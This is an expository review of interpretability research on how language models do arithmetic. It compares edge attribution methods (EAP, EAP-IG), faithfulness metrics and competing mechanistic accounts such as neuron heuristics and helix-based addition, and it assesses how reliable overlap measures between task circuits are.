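EAP-IG is better than EAP because it does better on the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a circuit. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its scores always had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's individual scores were about as inaccurate as EAP's, and EAP ranked the full list of edges better. On subject-verb agreement, EAP-IG gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which the circuit needs. EAP underrated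 that edge, and its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges.

None of those six tasks was a sum. The closest was the comparison of years, where EAP-IG's advantage was small, around 0.1 in faithfulness for small circuits. On a task about who gives what to whom, faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both methods, while circuits built from real patching quickly passed 0.8. This is direct evidence that EAP-IG can miss important edges, and there is no comparable check for arithmetic in the models that the two main studies used.

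Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in gradient estimates arises in the network after the patched component. Corrections based on the component's own curve therefore fail, and one made estimates worse than no correction at all. Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term, which measures how the gradient changes along the direction of the swap. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. They also estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size. This seems to clash with the five GPU-hours above, probably because EAP-IG blends the prompt once for all edges, while the standard technique blends each component's activation separately.

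Neither main study used this correction. Their circuits contain the edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, and some of those rankings are probably wrong.

### Cutting the circuit

Once every edge has a score, the researchers sort the edges by size, ignoring the sign. An edge that works against the right answer is still part of how the model handles the sum, so they keep it if its effect is large. Then they have to decide where to stop. Kisako and colleagues use three cut-offs:

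- the top 2.5% of edges
- the top 5% of edges
- the smallest set that recovers more than 85% of the model's performance

The third is close to the rule that Hanna and colleagues used in 2026. The fixed cut-offs make all circuits the same size, so they are easier to compare, but a circuit may then include thousands of unnecessary edges or lack some that its task needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2.5% of the edges is at least 12,500.

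Selecting the highest-scoring edges can also leave some that no path in the circuit leads into or out of. These edges are useless, so the 2024 method removes them. That paper also uses a greedy search that starts from the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far, so every edge it adds has a path to the output.

The test of the result is faithfulness:

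F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

In this formula, m is the full model's score on the clean prompt, m_∅ is its score on the corrupted prompt, and m_C is the score when the circuit's edges have their clean values and all other edges have corrupted ones. In the invented example, m is 6 and m_∅ is −4. If the circuit scores 4.5, then F = (4.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.85, which is the third cut-off. A value above 1 means that the circuit scores higher than the full model, usually because it leaves out edges that lower the score. Kisako and colleagues calculate F for each pair and average the results, so pairs whose clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal can distort the average. If the two scores differ by only 0.1, a change of 0.5 in m_C changes that pair's F by 5.

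The same formula also gives the faithfulness of one task's circuit on another task. On their own tasks, the top 2.5% circuits did very differently:

| Model | Accuracy on sums in figures | Faithfulness: sums in figures | Faithfulness: spelling the same expressions out | Faithfulness: subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.8% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
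| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6% | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

In every model, the circuit for sums recovers about 60% of the gap or less, well short of 85%. Either the model spreads its arithmetic over many edges with small effects, or EAP-IG ranks some of the important edges too low. These results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a top 2.5% circuit for sums is only part of the mechanism, while the same cut-off probably keeps more edges than needed for agreement and for spelling out. The 85% rule corrects for this by letting the circuits differ in size.

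### What replaces the rest of the model

Faithfulness depends on what researchers substitute for the activations outside the circuit. Zeros are the simplest choice but can disrupt everything the model does, and adding random noise to the token vectors has a similar drawback.

Another option is the mean, a component's average output over many prompts. Nikankin and colleagues average over all their arithmetic prompts. The average keeps what those prompts share, such as the fact that the model is dealing with a sum, but blurs differences such as the numbers and the operator. Both main studies instead use the activations from the corrupted prompt. The model really produces these values, so they are less likely to put it in an abnormal state. They also carry a definite wrong answer, so the circuit has to overcome a push towards 18, whereas means carry little information about any particular sum.

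According to the 2024 paper, mean activations and corrupted activations should give similar results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, are less optimistic. They list six choices that researchers make in such tests, including the kind of replacement, whether to replace whole components or single edges, and whether to replace them at every token position. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on published circuits, the faithfulness scores often changed greatly, and they conclude that a score partly reflects the method used to test the circuit.

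For Llama models with 8 billion parameters, Nikankin and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit, averaged over four operators, while the top 2.5% circuit of Kisako and colleagues scores 0.58. The first circuit consists of whole components and was tested on two-number sums that the model had already answered correctly, with everything else replaced by means. Its metric is the logit of the right answer as a share of the highest logit. The second circuit consists of single edges and has to keep 27 ahead of 18 on sums with three numbers, with corrupted activations everywhere else. This test is much harder, so the lower score doesn't show that the second circuit is a worse account of how the model adds.

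## What the arithmetic circuit computes, and whether studies agree

Extracting a circuit identifies its components but doesn't explain how they turn 25 and 3 into 28. Researchers who have examined how arithmetic circuits work agree that attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers produce the answer. They disagree about how the MLP layers do it.

### The route through the model

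Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave an early causal account. They mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using questions in words such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", each preceded by two solved examples. They patched one attention or MLP layer at a time, at a single token, with activations from a question with different numbers, and measured how much the probabilities of the two questions' answers changed.

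Three places in the model had large effects: the first MLP layer at the two number tokens, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. But a layer that only passed the numbers along would also have a large effect. To find where the answer first appears, the researchers paired questions with different numbers and the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component that carries the numbers between the two questions still disturbs the model, but swapping one that carries the answer changes almost nothing, because both answers are 32.

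The attention layers had much the same effect as before. The share of the total MLP effect that came from the last-token MLP layers in the second half of the model fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, and three other models showed the same drop. These layers therefore hold the answer. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on problems with three numbers, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. The late layers' share of the MLP effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%, which links them to the ability to calculate.

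Stolfo and colleagues then compared arithmetic with two other tasks. In one, GPT-J only had to find a number in the prompt, as in "Paul has 6 apples and 9 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" In the other, it had to complete a fact, such as which country Paris is the capital of. The late MLP layers accounted for 8.7% of the effect on the number task and 4.2% on the facts. Within layer 19, the researchers ranked the 4,096 entries of the MLP output by their effect on each task and compared the top 400:

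| Pair of tasks | Overlap of the top 400 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and in number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and finding a number | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and facts | 9–10% |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% |

Although all these tasks were in words, arithmetic and facts did not overlap beyond chance. This evidence covers only one layer of one model, and the paired questions differed only in their numbers or subject, so most of the processing that sentences share would have cancelled out.

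Nikankin and colleagues traced the route in more detail, using prompts that contained only arithmetic. In Llama-3 8B, three heads do most of the copying for every operator. A head in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second number and one in layer 16 copies the first. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six of the model's 1,024 heads, while multiplication needed 20. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream, and these succeeded only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 onwards.

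### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama-3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J add by a general algorithm, such as column addition, or recall sums from their training data. They found something in between, with individual MLP neurons acting as simple rules, which the paper calls heuristics. Each neuron fires for some numerical pattern in the sum, and many of them then raise the logits of answers that fit the pattern. Together these rules usually produce the answer, though no single rule does.

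About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers were enough for high faithfulness. The researchers patched each neuron separately and, for each operator, kept the 200 with the largest effect in each of these layers, or 3,200 in total. On average, the sets for two operators shared 54% of their combined neurons, so the paper treats each operator as having its own circuit at the neuron level.

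The researchers sorted these neurons into types by running every pair of numbers up to 300 through the model.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example from Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | subtractions with a result divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | a number or the result has certain digits in certain places | additions with a result whose tens digit is 6 |
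| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | subtractions of a number from itself, where the neuron promotes 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | the result is one of a few unrelated numbers | a neuron that promotes 4, 5 and 7 |

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is below 50. These neurons often don't promote any sensible answer, and the researchers think the neurons supply information to later layers. The first MLP layer seems to do similar work on each number separately. It has one neuron that fires for numbers above 100 and another for numbers that end in 8.

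The classification covered 91% of the important neurons, but the test was lenient. For a rule that fits, say, 1,000 sums, the researchers took the 1,000 sums to which the neuron responded most strongly and accepted the rule if at least 60% of those sums obeyed it. They set this threshold by judging errors by hand and wrote the list of rules themselves. They acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

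### One sum as a vote

The paper's running example is "226 - 68 =", which equals 158. The table shows how four heuristics could produce this answer. The heuristics are of the types above, and the interval from 150 to 180 comes from a real neuron in layer 24, but the sizes of the pushes are invented.

| Heuristic that fires | Push | 158 | 168 | 148 | 153 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
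| Result ends in 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Tens digit of result is 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Result is even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Every wrong answer in the table fits at least one rule, but only 158 fits all four. Applying the rules doesn't require knowing the exact answer. A rough difference is enough to place the result between 150 and 180, and the last digits, 6 and 8, determine that it ends in 8.

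The table also shows why losing one rule need not produce a wrong answer. Without the rule about even results, 158 still has the highest score, 3.5 to 2.7, but without the rule about the tens digit it ties with 168. In the real model, thousands of neurons contribute, and other rules usually make up for part of a lost one.

### Knock-outs and training

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by setting to zero all the neurons of one heuristic, such as "the first number is even", and comparing accuracy on sums that fit the rule with accuracy on sums that did not. Accuracy on the sums that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on the others. General damage from zeroing neurons should have hurt both groups about equally, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

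For each sum, they then removed the neurons whose rules it satisfied. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from those whose rules the sum did not satisfy. They could therefore use a sum's numbers and answer to predict which neurons it needed.

Sums the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, on average, than sums it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But those neurons together contributed slightly less to the correct answer. Some failed to fire when they should have, and others contributed only weakly.

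The researchers also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They ran the same tests on copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved during training and published, from step 23,000, the earliest copy that did arithmetic reasonably well, to the end at step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and those already present in a given copy accounted for an average of 79% of what all its heuristics contributed. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy, so the researchers found no sign of a different early mechanism. However, even the finished Pythia-6.9B got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so these results describe only the minority of problems it could solve.

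### Adding numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models do use an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99.

They began with how the models represent a single number. In GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and other parts repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The paper combines these, together with a period of 100, into one shape, a helix:

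B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period works like a clock face on which the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles, and for this reason the method is called the Clock algorithm. For 25 + 3:

| Period | Angle of 25 | Angle of 3 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | remainder 3 after division by 5 |
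| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | ends in 8 |
| 100 | 90° | 10.8° | 100.8° | 28, or 128 |

The last row alone nearly gives the answer, but 28 and 29 are only 3.6° apart on that clock face. They are 36° apart on the face with period 10, so the shorter periods reduce the effect of small errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the alternative of adding along a straight line. They fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number representations (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for answers below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

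The main causal evidence comes from patching. The researchers corrupted the first number and then restored the model's own representation of it, which raised the logit of the right answer by as much as 8.34. Restoring only the fitted nine-component helix raised it by 7.21, and restoring only nine principal components, the directions of greatest variation, raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably isn't a complete description of how GPT-J represents numbers.

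In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the answer, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly ten in more than 70% of cases, which would be expected if the helix's period-10 component were easier to read than its larger-scale components. The researchers tested whether failed carrying explained these errors and found that it didn't.

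How GPT-J adds the angles is still unexplained. It could use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but the researchers could not find this calculation in its layers. The answer's helix explained less of the computation in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J. The researchers think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLP layers have a more complicated, gated design.

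### Separate paths and separate digits

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) offered another account, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that account, as *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) describes it, one path estimates the rough size of the result and another works out its last digit. For 25 + 3, the first path would only need to narrow the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 24 to 33, because 28 is the only number in that range that ends in 8.

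Baeumel and colleagues propose that separate groups of MLP neurons handle each digit position in parallel. For 347 + 231, they would compute 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2. This would be surprising in a model such as Llama-3, which reads 347 as one token. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguished one digit problem from another, for example by responding similarly to every sum with 7 + 1 in the units. They then ran the model on one sum while setting the neurons for one digit to the values they had taken on a different sum. If the units neurons in 347 + 231 = 578 are given their values from 261 + 512 = 773, the model should answer 573.

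In Llama-3 8B, this changed the answer to the predicted one in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama-3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. In Olmo 2 7B, an open model, they ranged from 44% to 54%.

The separation between units and tens is real but incomplete. Swapping the units neurons in Llama-3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. The predicted answer gained 31 of those points, and an answer with both the tens and the units from the other sum gained 11. About 30 points went to answers that did not combine the two results, which suggests that the swap also disrupted the calculation. These sums involved no carrying, so the digits did not need to interact. The researchers studied carrying separately and concluded that it uses the same mechanisms.

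### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement between studies is about how to describe the circuit. For example, if a neuron fires whenever the result of an addition ends in 8, Nikankin and colleagues would class it as a digit-pattern heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would model it as a wave with a period of 10. Baeumel and colleagues would put it in the units circuit, and Lindsey and colleagues would put it in the path for the last digit. Similarly, a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 could belong to a range heuristic, to the long-period parts of the helix or to the path for approximate size.

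The accounts conflict on whether the model assembles the whole answer before it produces logits. In the Clock account it does, by about layer 18 in GPT-J. In the heuristic account, neurons make separate contributions, and the answer may exist only as their total. The knock-out experiments can't settle this, because removing the neurons that respond to a sum would also damage a model that used the Clock. The patching evidence for an answer helix favours the Clock in GPT-J, but many heuristics that each wrote a partial answer might together produce something that looks like a helix.

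Some neurons fit one account better than another. A neuron for results divisible by 8 matches none of the helix's four periods, and it fits the digit account poorly because divisibility by 8 depends on the last three digits together. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 also fits the digit account poorly, because that range depends on both the hundreds and the tens digits. However, a bag of unrelated rules would not explain why one helix with nine components recovers most of the effect of GPT-J's own number representation.

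The models may also differ. Knocking out the heuristics had larger effects in Llama-3-70B than in GPT-J and Pythia, while the answer helix was stronger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama-3.1-8B. A model could also use several methods at once, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock may be only one of them.

### Why the numbers do not line up

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied longer expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2), mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To read values from the model's activations, they inserted the activations into a blank expression made of zeros. The model gathered the numbers at the last token and calculated there, rather than working through the expression token by token. For some expressions, an intermediate result, such as the 4 in this example, appeared at that position and then faded in later layers as the final result grew stronger. Neither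 a one-step vote nor a single turn of the Clock fully describes this process.

They found their circuit with EAP-IG, as did Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues.

| Study | Models | Unit | Replacement for activations | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B, Goat (LLaMA trained further on arithmetic) | layers; MLP output entries in one layer | values from another question | questions in words after two solved examples |
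| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | heads, MLP layers, neurons | values from another sum to find parts; means to test the circuit; zeros for knock-outs | bare sums with numbers up to 300, four operators |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | features (the helix), heads, neurons | values from another sum, fitted helices; means for unselected neurons | additions up to 99 + 99 after a short instruction |
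| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama-3 8B and 70B, Olmo 2 7B, Gemma-2 9B | neurons | values from another sum | three-digit sums without carrying after one solved example |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3 8B, Phi-4, Gemma-2 9B | edges, separately at each token | values from another expression | expressions with several operators, some with brackets |
| Hanna and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | edges | values from another sum | bare sums |
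| Kisako and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, three sizes of Qwen3, Gemma-2-2B | edges | values from another sum | three-number sums inside a short English frame |

Studies report arithmetic circuits of very different sizes. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the neurons in each later layer, while about 60% of the neurons in a layer, on average, belonged to one of the digit circuits that Baeumel and colleagues found for addition in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons that change the answer when patched, whereas Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varies with the digits, whether or not the answer depends on them. Studies also define "neuron" differently. In GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues use the word for the 4,096 entries of an MLP layer's output, but most later researchers use it for the 16,384 units inside the layer.

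Edge results are also hard to compare across studies. The top 1% of edges recovered an average of 85% of the model's performance in Li and colleagues' study, while the top 2.5% recovered about 60% or less in Kisako and colleagues'. Li and colleagues count an edge separately at every token, so their 1% comes from a much larger and finer set. They also used a different model and a metric based on the whole output distribution, so the gap is weak evidence about which circuit is better.

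Studies also differ in their prompts and number ranges. GPT-J got 23% of additions right in the bare format with numbers up to 300, but 80.5% with numbers up to 99 after the instruction "Output ONLY a number." Researchers who keep only correct answers therefore study quite different sets of sums from the same model.

These differences don't affect comparisons within one study, which uses the same method for every task. But the neuron results suggest a limit on the edge circuits that Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues compare. Those circuits treat each MLP layer as a single node, so a sum and a grammar task could both rely on the edge between two MLP layers while using different neurons inside them. The shared edge would still count as overlap, which could make arithmetic and language look more alike than they are. Treating each layer as a single node wouldn't hide neurons that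 two formats of a sum do share, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports a compact set of neurons used for symbols, word problems and code.

### Number comparison across architectures

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models solve the same numerical task in the same way in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. They used comparisons such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and swapped the two numbers to make the corrupted prompt. Six models from three families got at least 98% of the comparisons right.

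In the four Qwen models, one or two attention heads stood out. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoring the output of one head in layer 24 recovered 37% of the gap between the corrupted and clean prompts. Another head in that layer recovered 20%, and the next best recovered 7%. Yes and no cases became clearly separate along the two main directions of variation only after layer 24. The researchers concluded that these heads create the "greater than" signal. Adding this signal's direction to a head's output, or subtracting it, could often flip the model's answer.

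In Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, the two cases were already separate before the layers with the strongest heads. The researchers concluded that these heads amplify an existing signal, and that the comparison is spread over more of the model. Tokenization can't fully explain the difference from Qwen2.5, because Gemma-2 also splits numbers into single digits.

The contrast between families is less sharp than the paper suggests. Llama's best head recovered 23% of the gap and its second best 9%, a clearer lead than in Qwen2.5-7B (22% and 13%). Only Gemma's top two heads were nearly equal, at 8% and 7%. The plots show only the two directions of greatest variation, so they could miss a weaker signal in the Qwen models before layer 24.

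Comparing two numbers is also simpler than adding them and requires only a yes or no. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about addition circuits, because two models with high accuracy don't necessarily use the same mechanism. Most of the detailed work on addition is on GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. Kisako and colleagues took four of their five models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-2 families, where the heuristic and Clock accounts have been tested much less.

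## How two circuits are compared, and how far to trust the comparison

The two main studies compare a circuit for sums with a circuit for a language task in two ways. They count the edges that the circuits share, and they test how well a model does one task when only the other task's circuit is working normally. The two measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of circuits. Both also depend on factors unrelated to arithmetic or grammar, such as the size of the circuits and the sample of prompts used to find them.

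### Counting shared edges

The usual count is intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index. It divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoU is 0 when two circuits share nothing and 1 when they are identical, and it doesn't matter which circuit comes first. Recall does depend on the direction. The recall of B by A is the share of B's edges that A also contains:

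recall of B by A = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Suppose a circuit for sums has ten edges, a circuit for subject-verb agreement has four, and they share three. Together they have eleven different edges, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 3/11, or 0.27. The shared edges make up 0.75 of the agreement circuit and 0.30 of the sum circuit.

The IoU of two circuits can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. Even if the sum circuit contained all four agreement edges, for example, the IoU would be only 4/10. The circuits Hanna and colleagues compared in 2026 differ a lot in size because of the 85% rule. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, while the circuit for Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads a list of objects and gives the colour of one, contained 3.00%. Two circuits of these sizes can't have an IoU above about 0.24, so a score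 of 0.12 would be half the maximum for them but only about an eighth of the maximum for two circuits of equal size. Kisako and colleagues avoid this limit by using fixed cut-offs.

Recall favours large circuits, since a circuit with more edges contains more of any other circuit. Hanna and colleagues used recall to check whether functional circuits contain the formal ones, as the sentence-form confound would suggest. Circuit size seemed to explain most of the pattern. Most circuits covered the small circuits for agreement and gendered pronouns well, but covered the larger formal circuits less well. One of these larger circuits, for "Roses are a type of", covered many functional circuits better than they covered it. The researchers concluded that functional circuits do not contain formal circuits as a whole.

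### What two random circuits would share

Two circuits would share some edges even if researchers had picked the edges at random. If each circuit contains a random share p of the model's edges, then on average

expected IoU ≈ p / (2 − p)

The chance value of IoU is 0.013 for circuits with 2.5% of the edges and 0.026 for circuits with 5%. An IoU of 0.1, close to the average for sums and formal tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study, would be about eight times the chance value for circuits with 2.5% of the edges.

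Hanna and colleagues use a hypergeometric distribution to calculate how likely a given overlap is. It describes drawing a edges at random, without replacement, from a model with N edges, and counting how many of them belong to another circuit with b edges:

P(k shared edges) = C(b, k) · C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. In a model with half a million edges, a 2.5% circuit has 12,500. Two random circuits of that size would share about 313 edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 17. An IoU of 0.1 requires about 2,270 shared edges, more than 100 standard deviations above that average, and even an IoU of 0.015 would be about three standard deviations above it. Nearly all the overlaps that Hanna and colleagues found were significantly above chance by this test, but it is so easy to pass that a significant result is only weak evidence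 that two tasks have anything in common.

The test is easy to pass because it treats every edge as equally likely to be in a circuit. But a circuit has to form unbroken paths from the input to the logits, and some kinds of component appear in almost every circuit. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP layer of the model in every circuit, and almost all the edges common to all circuits ran from one MLP layer to another. Llama-3 8B has only 496 of these MLP-to-MLP edges, about 0.1% of the total. If the extraction method tends to select them whatever the task, any two circuits will overlap more than random ones.

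A study with much coarser circuits shows how large this effect can be. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, keeping the top 10% of these components for each prompt. Gemma-2-2B has 234 such components, 26 of which are MLP layers. Its circuits had roughly 23 components each, almost all of them MLP layers. Two random sets of 23 components would have an IoU of about 0.05, but two random sets of 23 MLP layers would have an IoU of about 0.79. The circuits for different tasks had average IoUs of 0.83 and 0.88 in the two versions of the model they tested. These values are far above the first baseline but only 0.04 and 0.09 above the second, so the concentration of the circuits in MLP layers accounts for most of the overlap.

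Hanna and colleagues removed the shared MLP network from every circuit. The circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. They conclude that the shared network drives most of the overlap, which seems inconsistent with so small a change. The shrinkage is also hard to reconcile with the original median IoU of 0.11. If at least half of every circuit were edges common to all circuits, any two circuits would have an IoU of at least one third. The researchers probably removed more than the common edges, for example all the edges attached to the shared layers.

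A fairer baseline would use random circuits that have the same mix of component types and the same spread over layers, and that also form unbroken paths. Without that baseline, the best guide is the IoU of other pairs of tasks in the same study. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to are almost the same task, and their circuits had an IoU of 0.43. The circuits for the three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects in a text had an average IoU of 0.27 with one another. The median for all pairs was 0.11, so an IoU of about 0.1 is typical of unrelated tasks.

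### Running one task on another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness measures whether one circuit can do another circuit's job. The formula is the one for ordinary faithfulness, but with task A's circuit running on the prompts of task B:

F(A on B) = (m_B(A) − m_B(∅)) / (m_B − m_B(∅))

m_B(A) is the score on task B with only task A's circuit intact. The result usually changes if the two tasks are swapped. For example, sums might need a component that agreement doesn't, and a circuit without it would fail on sums.

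The ten-edge and four-edge circuits show how this measure can disagree with IoU. Suppose that on agreement prompts, "are" scores 5 points above "is" in the full model and 5 points below it when every edge is corrupted, a gap of 10. The four agreement edges, a, b, c and d, contribute 6, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points of that gap. These effects are invented, and the example assumes that they can be summed.

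| Agreement edges in the sum circuit | IoU | Recall of the agreement circuit | Faithfulness of the sum circuit on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c and d | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| only a | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

In the second case, the circuits share only one edge, but that edge accounts for most of the performance. IoU gives the same weight to an edge that contributes 6 points and one that contributes 0.5, whereas cross-task faithfulness reflects the difference.

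In a real model the effects don't simply add up, because edges work in chains. If one link is missing, the rest of the chain may contribute nothing. Hanna and colleagues gave an example in 2024, using the task in which John gives a bottle of milk to Mary, whose circuit in GPT-2 small other researchers had already traced by hand. The smallest circuit from edge attribution patching (EAP) that contained at least 90% of the hand-traced circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. On the task of comparing years, the equivalent circuit reached 51%. On subject-verb agreement, the team compared circuits of about 250 edges with one built from real patching. The plain EAP circuit shared more edges with it than the EAP-IG circuit did, but was much less faithful.

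All three examples compare two circuits for the same task, so they aren't direct evidence about circuits for different tasks. But if a circuit can share 90% of another's nodes and still fail at the same task, the number of shared parts can't reliably show whether two tasks use the same mechanism.

In the 2026 study, IoU and cross-task faithfulness also disagree across tasks. The median IoU was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 and 0.14 within the two groups, but only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other between the groups. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks formed a separate cluster, but grouping by IoU did not produce this split. The separation is modest, because even within a group a typical circuit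 recovered only about a tenth of another task's performance.

Larger circuits tend to score higher on cross-task faithfulness, although in this study the large circuit for tracking which object is in which box did poorly on other tasks. The measure also gives little information about edges that work against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score well without containing the full mechanism. Hanna and colleagues accept this limitation because, in their view, a set of edges that helps with all the formal tasks would still count as a formal network.

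Scores on different tasks are also hard to compare when some circuits perform their own tasks better than others do. One solution is to divide a circuit's score on task B by the score of B's own circuit, but this makes a low score look better when B's own circuit is poor. In Gemma-2-2B, Kisako and colleagues' top 2.5% circuits for sums and for spelling sums out scored 0.41 and 0.92 on their own tasks. A circuit from another task that recovered 0.20 on both would get 0.49 on sums after the division, and 0.22 on spelling out. Dividing by 0.41 would be fairer if that were the most the method could recover on sums, but a circuit from another task could score higher because it might contain edges that the sum circuit missed. The undivided scores are safer, and a divided score should appear next to the scores it came from.

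Ideally, a measure would compare how much every edge matters to each task. Hanna and colleagues tried this in pilot experiments by comparing vectors of edge scores, but all the circuits came out about equally similar. They attribute this to EAP-IG, which ranks edges fairly well but estimates the size of their effects poorly.

### Extracting the same circuit twice

An IoU between the circuits for sums and agreement is only informative if extracting the circuit for sums again would produce a strongly overlapping circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average in a survey, and tested how much it changes with the sample. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the John and Mary task, subject-verb agreement and the comparison of years.

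One study made 100 new datasets for each task by bootstrap resampling (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed) and ran the whole extraction on each. Two of the resulting circuits for the same task and model had an average IoU of only 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with reworded prompts.

Some of this instability comes from the model itself. The researchers measured the true effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by patching it on one prompt at a time. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. Plain EAP added its own errors, and the standard deviation of its scores was often larger than their average. Changing the settings could matter even more than changing the data. On the year-comparison task, switching two options in EAP-IG produced circuits whose IoU with the median circuit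 was as low as 0.09.

These figures may overstate the problem for the larger circuits in the two main studies. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits of Méloux and colleagues had 3 to 33 edges, while an agreement circuit with 0.71% of half a million edges has about 3,500. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers its IoU with the original to 0.71. Many of the small circuits also matched the full model poorly. For the John and Mary task, they gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% of prompts or more. But large circuits include many edges with small and nearly equal scores, which small errors could easily reorder.

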